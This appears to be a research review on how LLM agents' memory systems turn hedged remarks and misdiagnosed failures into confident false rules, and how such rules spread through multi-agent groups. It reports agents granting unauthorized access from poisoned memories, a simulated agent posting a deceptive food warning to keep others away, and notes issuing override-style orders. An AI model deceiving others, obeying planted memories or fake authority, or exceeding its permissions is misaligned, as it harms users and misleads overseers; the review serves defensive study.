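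The HotpotQA figure appears to measure something different from the ALFWorld and WebShop figures that Dixit and colleagues compare it with. They explain it as the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected from one trial to the next, while the 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop are repetition rates. The 46 frozen questions are those that the agent never got right. Without the HotpotQA row, pass-or-fail feedback is still associated with more frozen memory than detailed feedback is, but the benchmarks differ in many ways besides feedback. On HumanEval, the remedy lowered the average repetition rate from 0.59 to 0.44 only because the agent solved two of the four problems at the first attempt and wrote no reflections on them. Repetition increased on the other two.

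The study's hypothesis is still sensible. An agent that learns only that it failed has to guess why, and it will tend to record the guess as fact.

### One false lesson in every prompt

A Reflexion memory is used for only one task, so a false diagnosis doesn't spread to others. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that carries its lessons to other tasks. The agent first collects successes and failures with Reflexion. A language model then compares them and maintains a shared list of rules. It can add new rules and edit, upvote or downvote existing ones. A new rule starts with an importance count of two. Each upvote or edit adds one, each downvote subtracts one, and the software deletes the rule when the count reaches zero. At test time, the prompt for every task includes the whole list.

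A false lesson could persist under these arrangements. Suppose the model misreads one failed merge and adds the rule "changes need two approvals". The rule survives unless the model downvotes it twice, and the attempts it reviews later may have nothing to do with approvals. The prompt also forbids mentioning the trials in the rules, to keep the rules general, so nothing in this rule would show that it came from a single failure. When Zhao and colleagues carried rules over to a new type of task, they told the agent in its prompt that following the resulting advice was "MANDATORY".

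Dixit and colleagues argue that ExpeL multiplies the harm of a confabulated lesson in this way, but they did not test it. They write that two votes of agreement would entrench a false rule. According to Zhao and colleagues, a new rule starts with a score of two before any votes, so the danger may be a little greater than Dixit and colleagues suggest. In a related experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an agent with no rules succeeded on 28% of HotpotQA tasks. Adding rules raised this to 39%, but only to 29% when the model also used the agent's reflections to write the rules. They suspect that hallucinations in the reflections misled the model.

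The closest thing to a direct test uses another system, ACE, which also puts its full list of lessons into every later prompt and never deletes any. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. The model Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 out of 100 without a list. It then wrote three lists from the same training tasks in different orders, with only pass-or-fail feedback, and its scores with those lists were 31.2, 17.7 and 8.7.

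To find the cause, the researchers included or left out groups of related lessons at random and compared the results. The worst group in the first list lowered performance by 31.8 points. One of its rules required the agent always to give a non-empty answer when closing a task, although many tasks should be closed without one. The agent answered 69.0% of those tasks with that group in the prompt, against 37.5% without it. ACE's component for reviewing lessons after use had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The rule applied to every task, so it received a tag whenever the agent followed it.

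Pham and colleagues explain that the reviewing component never sees the program that checks the answers, and "writes rules for an imagined validator". When they showed it which tests had failed, it wrote no rules of this kind. Two of the three lists it wrote with that feedback still lowered the score, because of other lessons in them. Among the experiments on failure, the rules for the imagined validator come closest to an invented norm, because they attribute to an authority requirements it does not impose. But they include no claim that anyone agreed to them, so they fail the test of collective standing.

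### Wrong lessons in newer models

MiniMax-M2.1, a much newer model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, also misdiagnoses some of its failures. For *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had three people check the stored lessons from simulated customer-service tasks, each of which the agent had failed at least once. When MiniMax-M2.1 reflected on its own attempts and saved the result directly, 22% of the lessons endorsed a mistake it had made. The share fell to 5% when other models compared several attempts and had to approve each lesson unanimously.

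In their illustration, a company doesn't let customers pay for reservation changes with travel certificates, so the system rejects an agent's attempt to do this. The agent mistakenly concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Its memory now contains a made-up procedure but not the company's actual rule, which was in the task description.

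Some failures happen by chance and have no cause worth learning. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 recent models a choice between two tools in 256 invented settings, with a log showing that one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, the better tool had failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson about it. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

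Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it in 39.1% of cases after reading its own lesson. Some of the switching was also defensible. The effect was about four times as large in settings where the log did not state that failures were independent, and where a recent failure might well have meant that the tool was broken. Nakayashiki tested the effect of reading one lesson once, and the lessons were presented as advice about tools, not as policy.

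An agent can also learn a false rule from a success. *Hippo* (2026) describes an early version of a memory system in which the model writing the lessons could see the reference answers. One task asked for code repositories with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that there were none. The model stored advice to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this reasonable-sounding lesson on three related tasks and answered "N/A" to all of them in all eight attempts, although suitable repositories existed. A later version stored instructions for sorting and checking the list, and succeeded every time. The developers had changed two things between versions, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered.

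Such errors may also explain a result in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), where some agents that had spent 30 hours in a game world did worse on building and throwing tasks than agents that had never seen it. The suggested reason, still a hypothesis, is that their notes contained false beliefs about the world. Different agents had recorded different false beliefs, and some had recorded none.

### A question that presupposes a rule

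The question "Who gives the second approval?" takes for granted that changes need two approvals. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition. If no such rule exists, a careful colleague would say so, but an agent may name somebody and save that answer to its memory.

Tests of the first half of this process give mixed results. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, while a Llama model went along with 50% and a Mistral model with almost 92%. The wording also affected the models' responses.

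*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are better at judging whether a user's claim is true. It treats as an open question whether this helps when the claim is assumed in a question. It also reviews work on health questions in which models agreed more often with a false claim the more strongly the question presupposed it. This suggests that "Since policy requires two approvals, who is the second?" is riskier than "Does policy require two approvals?"

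Training or prompting a model to object more often can also make it object wrongly. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which do better on questions with false presuppositions tend to do worse on ordinary ones, because their fact-checking step also rejects true presuppositions. This is easy to miss on many benchmarks, where false premises are far more common than in real users' questions. In a company with mostly genuine policies, users would probably turn the checking off if an agent kept denying that those policies existed.

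An older experiment shows a similar incentive. Taveekitworachai and colleagues told models to use an "Examples" section that did not exist, and Gemini Pro's score on trivia questions fell by about 64% relative to the normal prompt. They attribute the drop to the model declining to answer because the section was missing. The benchmark scored these refusals as wrong, even though declining was the right response to the instruction.

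These experiments deal with facts, health claims and missing text. None covers the rules of a group or tests whether the model later relies on its answer as a memory, so the second half of the route is untested in that form.

Memory software can also lead an agent to record a rule nobody made if its prompts presuppose one. A template with the heading "Rules agreed in this session" implies that there were some, and an instruction to write a lesson after every failure implies that every failure contains one. Nakayashiki tried an alternative instruction that used the same wording after successes and failures and invited the model to state when nothing needed to change. The rate of switching to the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Because the instruction differed from the original in both respects, the drop can't be attributed solely to the option to change nothing.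 Nakayashiki also cites research which found that models revising an agent's supporting software add safeguards against failures that never happened, which are close to rules that nobody had reason to make. One condition that leads models to do this is an instruction that presupposes failures.

### Official prose written to fit a role

Suppose the company calls its coding agent a "release manager" and asks it for a handover document. These documents usually have a section saying how many approvals a change needs. The agent has seen two people review a change, so it writes "Approvals required: 2". Nobody had asked it about approvals, and nothing had failed. The agent added the line because handover documents usually have one, and it wrote it as confidently as the lines around it.

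This route is the most speculative of the four. Many of the acts and protocols of Emergence World went through a real vote, so those are not examples of it. Nobody has compared an agent that has an official role with one that has the same history and no role.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the form of a note can override its content. GPT-4o mini wrote its ALFWorld reflections as numbered lists with headings such as "Clarify Task Requirements". Dixit and colleagues report that in one environment the agent then entered this planning text as its actions for nine trials in a row. Although the text looked like a procedure, the simulation returned "Nothing happens" every time. Pham and colleagues similarly conclude from the AppWorld experiments that the agent tags lessons as helpful when they sound right, whether or not they raise its score. If agents judge invented policies the same way,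 they will favor those that read most like real ones.

Researchers could test whether an agent's assigned role leads it to record rules nobody made. They could give several copies of the agent the same week of messages, in which nobody adopts any rule, and change only the job title. If the copies titled "compliance officer" record more team policies than those titled "assistant", the role is producing the extra policies.

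## How memory software turns a remark into a standing rule

Memory software can also produce a false rule from something a person really said. Suppose Dana, who works for an online shop, writes to the shop's support agent: "I think someone said refunds over $50 need a manager." Dana is unsure, and her source is unnamed and may have been reporting a decision or only suggesting one. The shop has no such rule. If the software stores the remark as policy and the agent starts holding back refunds, the entry is a confabulated norm.

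The following table shows how this could happen.

| Step | Text after the step | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's message | I think someone said refunds over $50 need a manager | |
| Extraction | Refunds over $50 need a manager's approval | Dana's doubt, both speakers, the chance that it was only a proposal |
| Merging | Store policy: managers handle complaints and approve refunds over $50 | The date, and the boundary between this claim and a true one |
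| Summarising | Managers approve refunds | The $50 limit |
| Retrieval | The same line, returned for any question about refunds | Any sign that other entries have better support |

The example is invented, but researchers have observed these kinds of loss separately, mostly in facts about individuals and lessons about tasks. None of the measurements below concerns a rule that a group had supposedly adopted. Much of the direct evidence comes from three 2026 preprints by one independent researcher, Alex Kwon, and so depends on one person's test sentences and labels.

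### Extraction

Mem0 is an open-source memory framework that researchers often use as a baseline. Its developers' paper, *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), describes a design in which a language model receives each new pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation. The model returns a list of facts worth keeping. Each fact has to make sense on its own, and the model can easily leave out phrases such as "I think someone said" when it writes one.

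In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave an unmodified copy of a later version, mem0 2.0.7, ten pieces of hedged hearsay. One was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." The software stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which drops the hedge and adds a date that was not in the message. Eight of the ten inputs produced a stored entry, and Kwon's checking tool flagged five of the eight. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from 31 to 86%. The tool compares an entry with its source using lists of hedging and attribution words, so it misses unfamiliar phrasings. About one in four of its flags on real output is a false alarm.

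Extraction can also turn a question into a fact. In a test on old business emails, someone asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report. A model stored this as "Lynn works with Steve in logistics." A similar mistake could turn "Should refunds over $50 need a manager?" into a rule.

The kind of error depends on the source. Among 29 bad entries from business email, Kwon found only two that had left out a hedge, who was speaking or the scope of the remark. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. Among 20 bad entries from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had left out a hedge, speaker or scope. These counts cover only the bad entries, not everything the software stored. Kwon was also the only person who labelled the emails, and a second pass, done blind on 40 of them, matched the first in only 28 cases.

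### Merging and summarising

After extraction, Mem0 looks up the ten stored entries most similar to each new fact. A language model then decides whether to add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. An update can combine a doubtful claim with a sound one. If the shop's memory already says, correctly, that managers handle complaints, an update can merge Dana's remark into that entry, and the two claims then appear equally reliable.

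Dates are also easy to lose. When Chhikara and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory feature, it did badly on questions about time, mainly because most of its entries had no timestamp even though the prompt asked for one. They were testing a competitor's product, and the result dates from early 2025. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a merging method that keeps the history. When a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, the software marks the old fact as no longer valid and links it to the new one. This preserves the order of events but doesn't establish whether the new value should replace the old one. If the software recorded Dana's remark as "the refund limit is $50", it would mark a genuine limit of $100 as no longer valid.

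Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that rewriting a memory can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. An agent worked through 15 tasks in a simulated science laboratory, either building a new memory for each task or continually merging new lessons into a single store. According to a language model that labelled the entries, the single store accumulated overgeneralised ones about five times as fast. The study's lessons were about tasks, but the $50 in Dana's remark is the same sort of condition.

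Summaries are most likely to lose a claim's uncertainty when space is short. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a model compressed 60 claims, each placed among filler notes, to 25 or 12 words per batch. Each claim carried its source and degree of certainty in brackets. A second model then judged whether the summary still presented the claim as uncertain. It did in 14% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much less was lost at looser word limits.

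At the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 52% of the claims altogether, kept 21% with their qualification and stored 28% as plain fact. The dropped claims are harmless, since no one will act on Dana's remark if it disappears, but the claims stored as plain fact are dangerous.

### Retrieval

Retrieval usually leaves hedges in place but doesn't rank hedged entries lower. Many systems convert each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the query's. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how close different versions of a claim were to "Alice's clearance is admin." On a scale where 1 means the same direction, versions with "probably", "might" and "reportedly" scored 0.91 or 0.92, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90. A search for refund rules would probably rank Dana's remark about as high as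 a real policy, even if the entry still contained "I think".

### How agents act on a confident memory

*Manufactured Confidence* also tests what agents do with such entries. In the main task, an agent controls access to resources and can grant, deny or escalate a request. Alice is a viewer, the lowest of four clearance levels, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin. In a second task, the agent approves, denies or escalates expenses, and its memory overstates the remaining budget. The first task is fairly close to a case of an invented office or permission, because a clearance is a status that someone has to confer.

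To separate the effect of wording from that of the software, Kwon put seven versions of each false memory directly into the prompt. The table gives the share of requests that five models wrongly granted or approved. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Wording of the false memory | Access control | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% on every model | 38% on every model |
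| "A user states" | 47 to 81% | 38% on every model |
| Forged official source | 81% on every model | 38% on every model |
| "Probably" | 0 to 40% | 5 to 38% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 to 40% | 3 to 38% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% on every model | 15 to 38% |
| Recorded but never checked | 0 to 1% | 0 to 5% |

The mix of requests determined the highest figures, 81% and 38%, and a model that reached them had acted on the false memory as if it were true. The agents therefore responded much more to how confidently a claim was worded than to its source. The pattern is weaker for budgets, where the only hedge that affected GPT-4o mini was an explicit note that nobody had reconciled the figure.

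A false memory can also make an agent refuse requests it should allow, as the refund rule would. When Alice was an admin but the memory confidently described her as a viewer, all three models in that test denied every legitimate request.

Preserving Dana's exact words would only partly help. In a further test on three models, "someone said" led to wrong grants in 35 to 45% of cases, compared with 85% for a plain statement. "Reportedly" made almost no difference on two of the three. Newer models may be more careful, since GPT-5.4 acted on hearsay in only 5% of cases, but GPT-5.4 mini still did in 41%.

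### The memory systems in the same study

Kwon ran the access task with two memory products, mem0 and LangChain's LangMem library, and with a third store that kept every message word for word. After someone mentioned that Alice had been promoted, both products stored her admin clearance as an unattributed fact in all ten runs, and the word-for-word store never did. Kwon then tested five phrasings of the message with different models doing mem0's extraction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini each stored four of the five as confident assertions, and Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stored all five.

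These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the five phrasings contain almost no hedges. One is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and another asks the agent to remember that Alice is now an administrator. An extractor that stores these as facts removes no doubt, because the speaker expressed none. The word-for-word store's perfect result is also partly due to how Kwon measured it. The measure exempted any entry containing a marker such as "said" or "user:", and that store put "user:" in front of every message.

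A smaller test used clearer hedges with Zep, a commercial service that stores facts as dated links between people and things. Across twelve fictional employees, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 cases. When the claim had an attribution, Zep removed it in all 12 cases. It kept the original messages, so someone could still check them, but an agent might retrieve only the confident version.

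Similar mistakes occurred when nobody was trying to deceive the agent. In some sessions Alice really had been an admin, but her clearance was later revoked in a conversation the memory never received. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the revocation came up in the same session, both products recorded it and the agent made no such mistakes. Each condition had only 16 requests. The entries behind these mistakes were outdated rather than invented, but the agent had no way to tell the difference.

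### Why the speaker's name gave no protection

A name identifies who made a claim, but not how sure that person was or whether they had any authority over the matter. "A user states that Alice is an admin" is still a flat assertion, and four of the five models in the access task treated it almost exactly like one. Only Haiku was noticeably more cautious, and it still granted 47% of requests. "A user thinks" reduced wrong grants to zero, presumably because of the verb.

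Memory software can record who made a remark but omit how unsure they were. With GPT-4o mini as the extractor, mem0 retained some attribution in three of the five phrasings but stored four of the five as confident claims. Dana's remark might become "Dana said refunds over $50 need a manager", which makes her sound sure of something she only half remembered and leaves out the person she heard it from. Because the memory includes her name, someone could still ask her about it later.

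The models' stated reasons suggest that the models fail in different ways. When the memory read "Alice is reportedly an admin", GPT-4o mini and Llama mentioned the uncertainty for none of the 19 requests they wrongly granted. Sonnet mentioned it for 18 of 19 and granted the requests anyway. Kwon identified these mentions by keyword. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its decision.

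### Remedies in the same study

Labelling the memory "unverified" reduced wrong grants with mem0 from 72% to between 28 and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the agent not to trust the memory reduced them to zero, but the agent then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. With that instruction, the shop's agent would send every refund request to a person.

Two other changes worked better. Three models made the right decision every time when they had access to a staff directory, although the experiment guaranteed that the directory was accurate. Kwon also told the extraction model to keep hedges and attributions. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were confident in the original. This instruction doesn't protect against an attacker who writes a confident lie.

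### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

If a hedge has probability p of surviving each rewrite, and the rewrites are independent, its chance of surviving n rewrites is pⁿ. If p is 0.2, for example, 4% of hedges would survive two rewrites. This figure only illustrates the formula and is not a measured rate. The 0.2 comes from the two extractors that left one phrasing in five tentative, and those five sentences concerned a single fictional employee and contained hardly any hedges.

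Each rate from *Explicit, Not Longer* is based on 360 trials. Kwon measured only a single rewrite, so the last two columns are calculated rather than measured.

| Starting rate | One rewrite | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, doubt in brackets | 14% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Haiku 4.5, doubt in a labelled field | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, doubt in brackets | 41% | 17% | 7% |
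| Sonnet 4.5, doubt in a labelled field | 56% | 31% | 18% |

All of these rates come from tests with very tight word limits, and they count a hedge as lost even when the whole claim was dropped. Survival is also probably not independent from one rewrite to the next, because some hedges are sturdier than others. Suppose half of them survive each rewrite 40% of the time and the other half never do. One in five hedges would survive the first rewrite, and 8% would survive two, twice the 4% expected if survival were independent. Software like Mem0 also rewrites an entry only when the model selects it for updating, so a hedge that survives extraction may last for months.

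There is better evidence that repeated rewriting damages lessons about tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

In a related experiment, accuracy was 43.2% with the usual procedure of editing old entries. Forbidding edits but allowing deletions raised it to 64.0%. In a version that could only add entries, hiding the existing notes from the model while it wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. Mistakes in old entries apparently influence new ones even when the software never edits them. Accuracy was highest, at 76.6%, when the raw record of each attempt was kept.

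### How often memory systems introduce errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built *HaluMem*, a benchmark that checks extraction, updating and question answering separately. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users, with a list of what a memory system should store after each session. GPT-4o judged the results.

On the shorter version, the stored entries of five systems scored between 32% and 62% for accuracy. Mem0's scored 61%. About 10,600 of its 16,300 entries corresponded to something it was supposed to store, and these scored 86%. This implies that the remaining entries scored only about 14%, so most of the inaccuracy came from entries there was no reason to save.

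The measure closest to an invented rule is how often the software ignores false details that the assistant mentions in passing and the user never confirms. Mem0 ignored 57% of these and MemOS ignored 45%. On a longer version padded with irrelevant conversation, Mem0 ignored 88%, but only because it stored very little, including just 3% of what it should have. The claims were about the fictional users' lives and tastes, not rules.

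Six systems also missed between 37% and 94% of the required updates on the shorter version, partly because they had never stored the earlier fact. If a shop dropped a refund rule, such a system might keep presenting it as current. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS. MemOS ranked first on most measures but was the worst at ignoring false details.

### The case for consolidation

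Consolidation greatly reduces the amount of text a model has to read. In tests by Chhikara and colleagues, Mem0 gave the model about 1,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per question instead of the full 26,000-token conversation. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds with the full conversation. Accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, a loss many businesses would accept.

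An outside comparison found a much larger loss of accuracy. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) tested a Mem0-based system that reduced conversations of about 100,000 tokens to 2,900. Using the system became cheaper than rereading the conversation after about ten questions and cost 26% less after twenty. But it answered only 49% of questions correctly, compared with 82% when the model had the full text. On the same set of conversations that Mem0's developers had used, the gap was 35 points, compared with six in the developers' test. The newer model in this comparison made much better use of the full text, which may explain part of the difference.

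Consolidation also requires ongoing computation. *MemForest* (2026) reports that Mem0 used 91% of its model time to maintain entries and 9% to extract them. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) argues that careful extraction is worth the extra computation because the software writes an entry once and reads it many times.

Storing everything can reduce accuracy. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), accuracy on pharmacology questions fell to 32% when a store held eight distracting items for every relevant one. A system that filtered items before storing them maintained 96.6% accuracy. This is a good reason to discard irrelevant messages, but not to rewrite the rest, which software can store in their original words.

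Keeping the original wording also helps only if the model takes it into account. With Kwon's word-for-word store and no warning label, four of the five models still acted on the claim about Alice as if it were established. Zhang and colleagues favour keeping raw records and consolidating them selectively, but accept that an ever-growing history isn't a long-term solution.

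## How an invented rule spreads through a group

An invented rule starts in one agent's notes. It spreads when that agent passes it on, a second agent stores it as fact, and the second agent passes it on again. Nobody seems to have traced an invented rule through all three steps. Researchers have traced imagined objects, planted facts and posted orders, each through some of the steps.

### Four channels and what they hide

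Suppose the coding agent with the false line about two approvals works alongside nine other agents. It can send one of them a direct message saying, "Team policy is two approvals, so please wait." The receiver can see who sent the message but not the sender's notes, so it can't tell whether the sender read the policy in a handbook, heard it from a third agent or made it up.

A similar message appears in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin in which agents on a grid search for food, reproduce, die and leave each other written notes. An agent called being0 told its neighbours that a community guide now emphasised "the upcoming check-in at step 5" and asked them to prepare their contributions. They could see that being0 had sent the message, but could not tell from it who had scheduled the check-in. Being0 sent it at timestep 26, so "step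 5" was either a stage in the group's own plan or already in the past. The receivers could also easily lose the sender's name, because each agent rewrites its memory at every step and can keep at most 250 tokens.

A shared file or board reaches more agents and often shows less about where its contents came from. Readers see the current text and must look for an edit history, if one exists. In TerraLingua, an agent sees only a note's name from a distance. When the agent is in the same cell as the note, its prompt also includes the note's content, but the published description of the prompt does not mention the note's author. Any agent in that cell can replace the text without changing the name.

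One TerraLingua agent posted a note called *FoodWarning1*, which stated that the southern area "is reported to have sparse food resources". Its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep others away from the food. The words "is reported" implied a source that didn't exist, and a reader could not tell the lie from an honest mistake. Official boards can also mislead readers when nobody lies. Residents of Emergence World prepared for Lux because the town hall had marked its creation as implemented.

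Summaries written for the whole group, such as minutes or a weekly digest, give the conclusion and perhaps the name of whoever wrote it up, but leave out the original messages and any objections to them. In TerraLingua, one guide combined earlier documents about exploration and told agents with different personalities how each should contribute. If one of those documents had contained an invented duty, the guide could have repeated it as part of the group's plan. If two agents each summarise the same false note, a third agent that reads both summaries may mistake them for independent confirmation. Nobody seems to have tested separately how shared summaries spread invented rules.

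The fourth channel is an artifact that outlives its author. TerraLingua's agents live for at most 100 timesteps, but a run can last 3,000 and a note can last indefinitely, so an agent that reads a note often can't ask the author about it. The equivalent in a company is a rules file written by someone who has left the project, or by an agent whose transcripts the software has deleted.

Real agents often have several of these channels. Those in *Agents of Chaos* had email, the chat service Discord and a file system in addition to persistent memory.

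### Imagined caves and treasure

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) gave an early demonstration that agents can come to share things that don't exist. They placed ten agents at random on an empty grid of 50 by 50 cells. All ten used a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and started with no memories or assigned personalities. At each of 100 steps, every agent sent a message to all agents within five cells, then rewrote its memory as a summary of the situation and chose a move.

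The grid contained only the agents, but they began to discuss a cave, a hill, a treasure and some trees. One cluster of agents discussed the cave and the hill, while another discussed the treasure and the trees. At step 10, agent 0 urged its neighbours to "find the hidden treasure or secret". Six steps later, it was discussing how to improve their chances of finding it and said the trees formed a pattern "almost like a map". By step 100, its memory contained an account of an alliance formed to find the treasure.

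The same memory contains something much closer to an invented institution. It records that the group has "established a hybrid decision-making system" combining votes with consensus, agreed on the importance of rotating leadership, and set up regular check-ins. Takata and colleagues present this as an example of how memories develop, and do not check whether the agents agreed to any of it. Some of it may have come from real suggestions, such as one agent's proposal in the other cluster to take turns leading the group for five tiles each. But the memory at least exaggerates how many agents had joined, because it describes all ten as exploring together when agent 9 had not been in a cluster since the first step.

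Agent 9 also casts doubt on the idea that the cave spread from agent to agent. "Cave system" was one of its most frequent phrases, although it was out of range when the cave first appeared in the others' messages at step 4. It probably invented a cave independently. Ten copies of one model with nearly identical prompts can easily invent the same thing, so a shared false belief doesn't prove that one agent got it from another. The source of the first mention is also unclear, because the paper attributes that message to agent 2, but its sender introduces itself as agent 4.

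The hashtags are better evidence of copying. Agent 0 introduced three of them at step 1, including "#agent0", which another agent would be unlikely to invent. Agent 1, in the same cluster, adopted them, and so did agent 8 when it joined later. Takata and colleagues interpret this as a social norm forming, but a hashtag is at most a convention, and none of these contained an instruction. In further runs with different message ranges, agents that could reach more other agents produced more hallucinations but fewer distinct hashtags.

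### Orders on the grid

The notes in TerraLingua include direct orders. In one run, a note called *command beacon* appeared at step 2603, with an order for all beings to report to position (0,6) and a threat of "decisive action" against those that did not. A second order followed nine steps later and added another hub. Four notes between steps 2664 and 2707 contained calls for independence, and the last described mandates as outdated. At step 2790, a new note contained an order for all beings to comply with directives and a threat to destroy unauthorised collaboration.

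Agents live for at most 100 steps, so the agent that wrote the note at step 2790 was not alive when the first two orders appeared. It may have learned about the command structure from surviving notes or older agents, or it may have come up with the same idea independently, as agent 9 probably did with the cave.

Orders like these are worded as binding on everyone, but no vote or office supports them. They are not clear cases of confabulated norms, because an agent can issue an unauthorized order without misremembering anything. The last note comes closest, since it refers to a "command mandate" as if one were already in force. The published sequence does not show whether any agent obeyed.

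An order can also change meaning when someone moves it. Agents in TerraLingua see positions relative to themselves, so if the author wrote (0,6) as it saw it, the order pointed to the right place only for a reader standing where the author had stood. Agents can pick up notes and carry them, and the same coordinates would then direct readers to a different place. A rule can change meaning in a similar way when a person copies it from one project's file into another's.

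Claims of authority also appeared in notes that the study classed as routine. A note called *SupremeOverride* contained instructions to disregard all previous alerts and focus on working together at (3,3), though the simulation has no office with the power to override anything. *TerraLingua* places the note in its lowest category, routine information, because it did not set up a lasting structure. Anyone searching only the rules and governance category would miss it.

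### Who reads the notes

Notes circulated mostly within communities. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a note's own community read it, compared with 6.0% of agents outside it. This difference is partly due to how the researchers defined communities. They grouped agents by how much the agents had interacted, and they counted handing over a note ten times as much as exchanging a message, so agents that shared notes were more likely to end up in the same community.

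Agents also built new notes from old ones. In the study's main condition, the longest chain of descent in each run averaged 175 links. The researchers estimated these links by having a language model infer them from what the agent writing each note had seen and remembered. The agents did not have this reconstruction, so an agent reading the end of a long chain could not trace a rule back to its first appearance.

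Agents could pass on norms without notes. In one condition they could write notes but never read them, and a language model that annotated the logs found more cultural norms per community there than in any other condition. The study suggests that these norms didn't last, because agents couldn't read a written record of them. This is plausible, but a count of norms does not measure how long each one survived. The annotations also don't separate norms that a group developed from norms that one agent wrongly believed it had.

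### How readily an agent adopts a group's false claim

The Mandela effect is a false memory shared by many people. It is named after a widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, when in fact he died in 2013. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of agents can produce the same effect in another agent.

They used 4,838 multiple-choice questions on history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialised subjects. A subject agent first answered each question alone. It then read comments from other agents, all instructed to argue for the same wrong answer, and answered again. The researchers varied the kind of group and the kind of memory, which gave four protocols:

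- *Generic, short-term:* agents without special roles each gave a misleading argument, and the subject answered immediately.
- *Generic, long-term:* the subject read the same kind of discussion, but a short summary replaced it before the subject answered again on its own.
- *Role-based, short-term:* five agents had separate jobs. The first stated the wrong answer, the second added details, the third agreed, the fourth spoke as an expert, and the fifth expressed doubt before giving in. The subject then answered immediately.
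- *Role-based, long-term:* the subject answered from a summary of that staged discussion.

The main measure is the reality shift rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

σ = (questions right before and wrong after) / (questions right before)

If an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right alone and then gets 20 of those 80 wrong with the group, its rate is 25%. The formula counts any wrong answer, including one the group didn't argue for.

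The table shows the rates for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Generic, short-term | Generic, long-term | Role-based, short-term | Role-based, long-term (doubtful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% | 56% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61% | 43% | 48% | 13% |
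| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 99% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 48% | 69% | 57% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. All gave up some correct answers, and most gave up a large share. Bigger models were not always safer. The largest Qwen3 model gave up 92% of its correct answers under at least one of the four protocols, compared with 89% for the smallest.

The last column can't be right for most models. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong on its own. If the discussion changed only 1.7% of its correct answers, its total error rate could be at most about 19%, but the study reports 39.3%. The same check fails for ten of the 13 models in that column and for none in the other three columns. Xu and colleagues use the last column to argue that GPT-5 recovers well from a staged discussion. The generic long-term result is consistent, but it supports a narrower claim, that GPT-5 recovers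 from a simple discussion.

### What made the group persuasive

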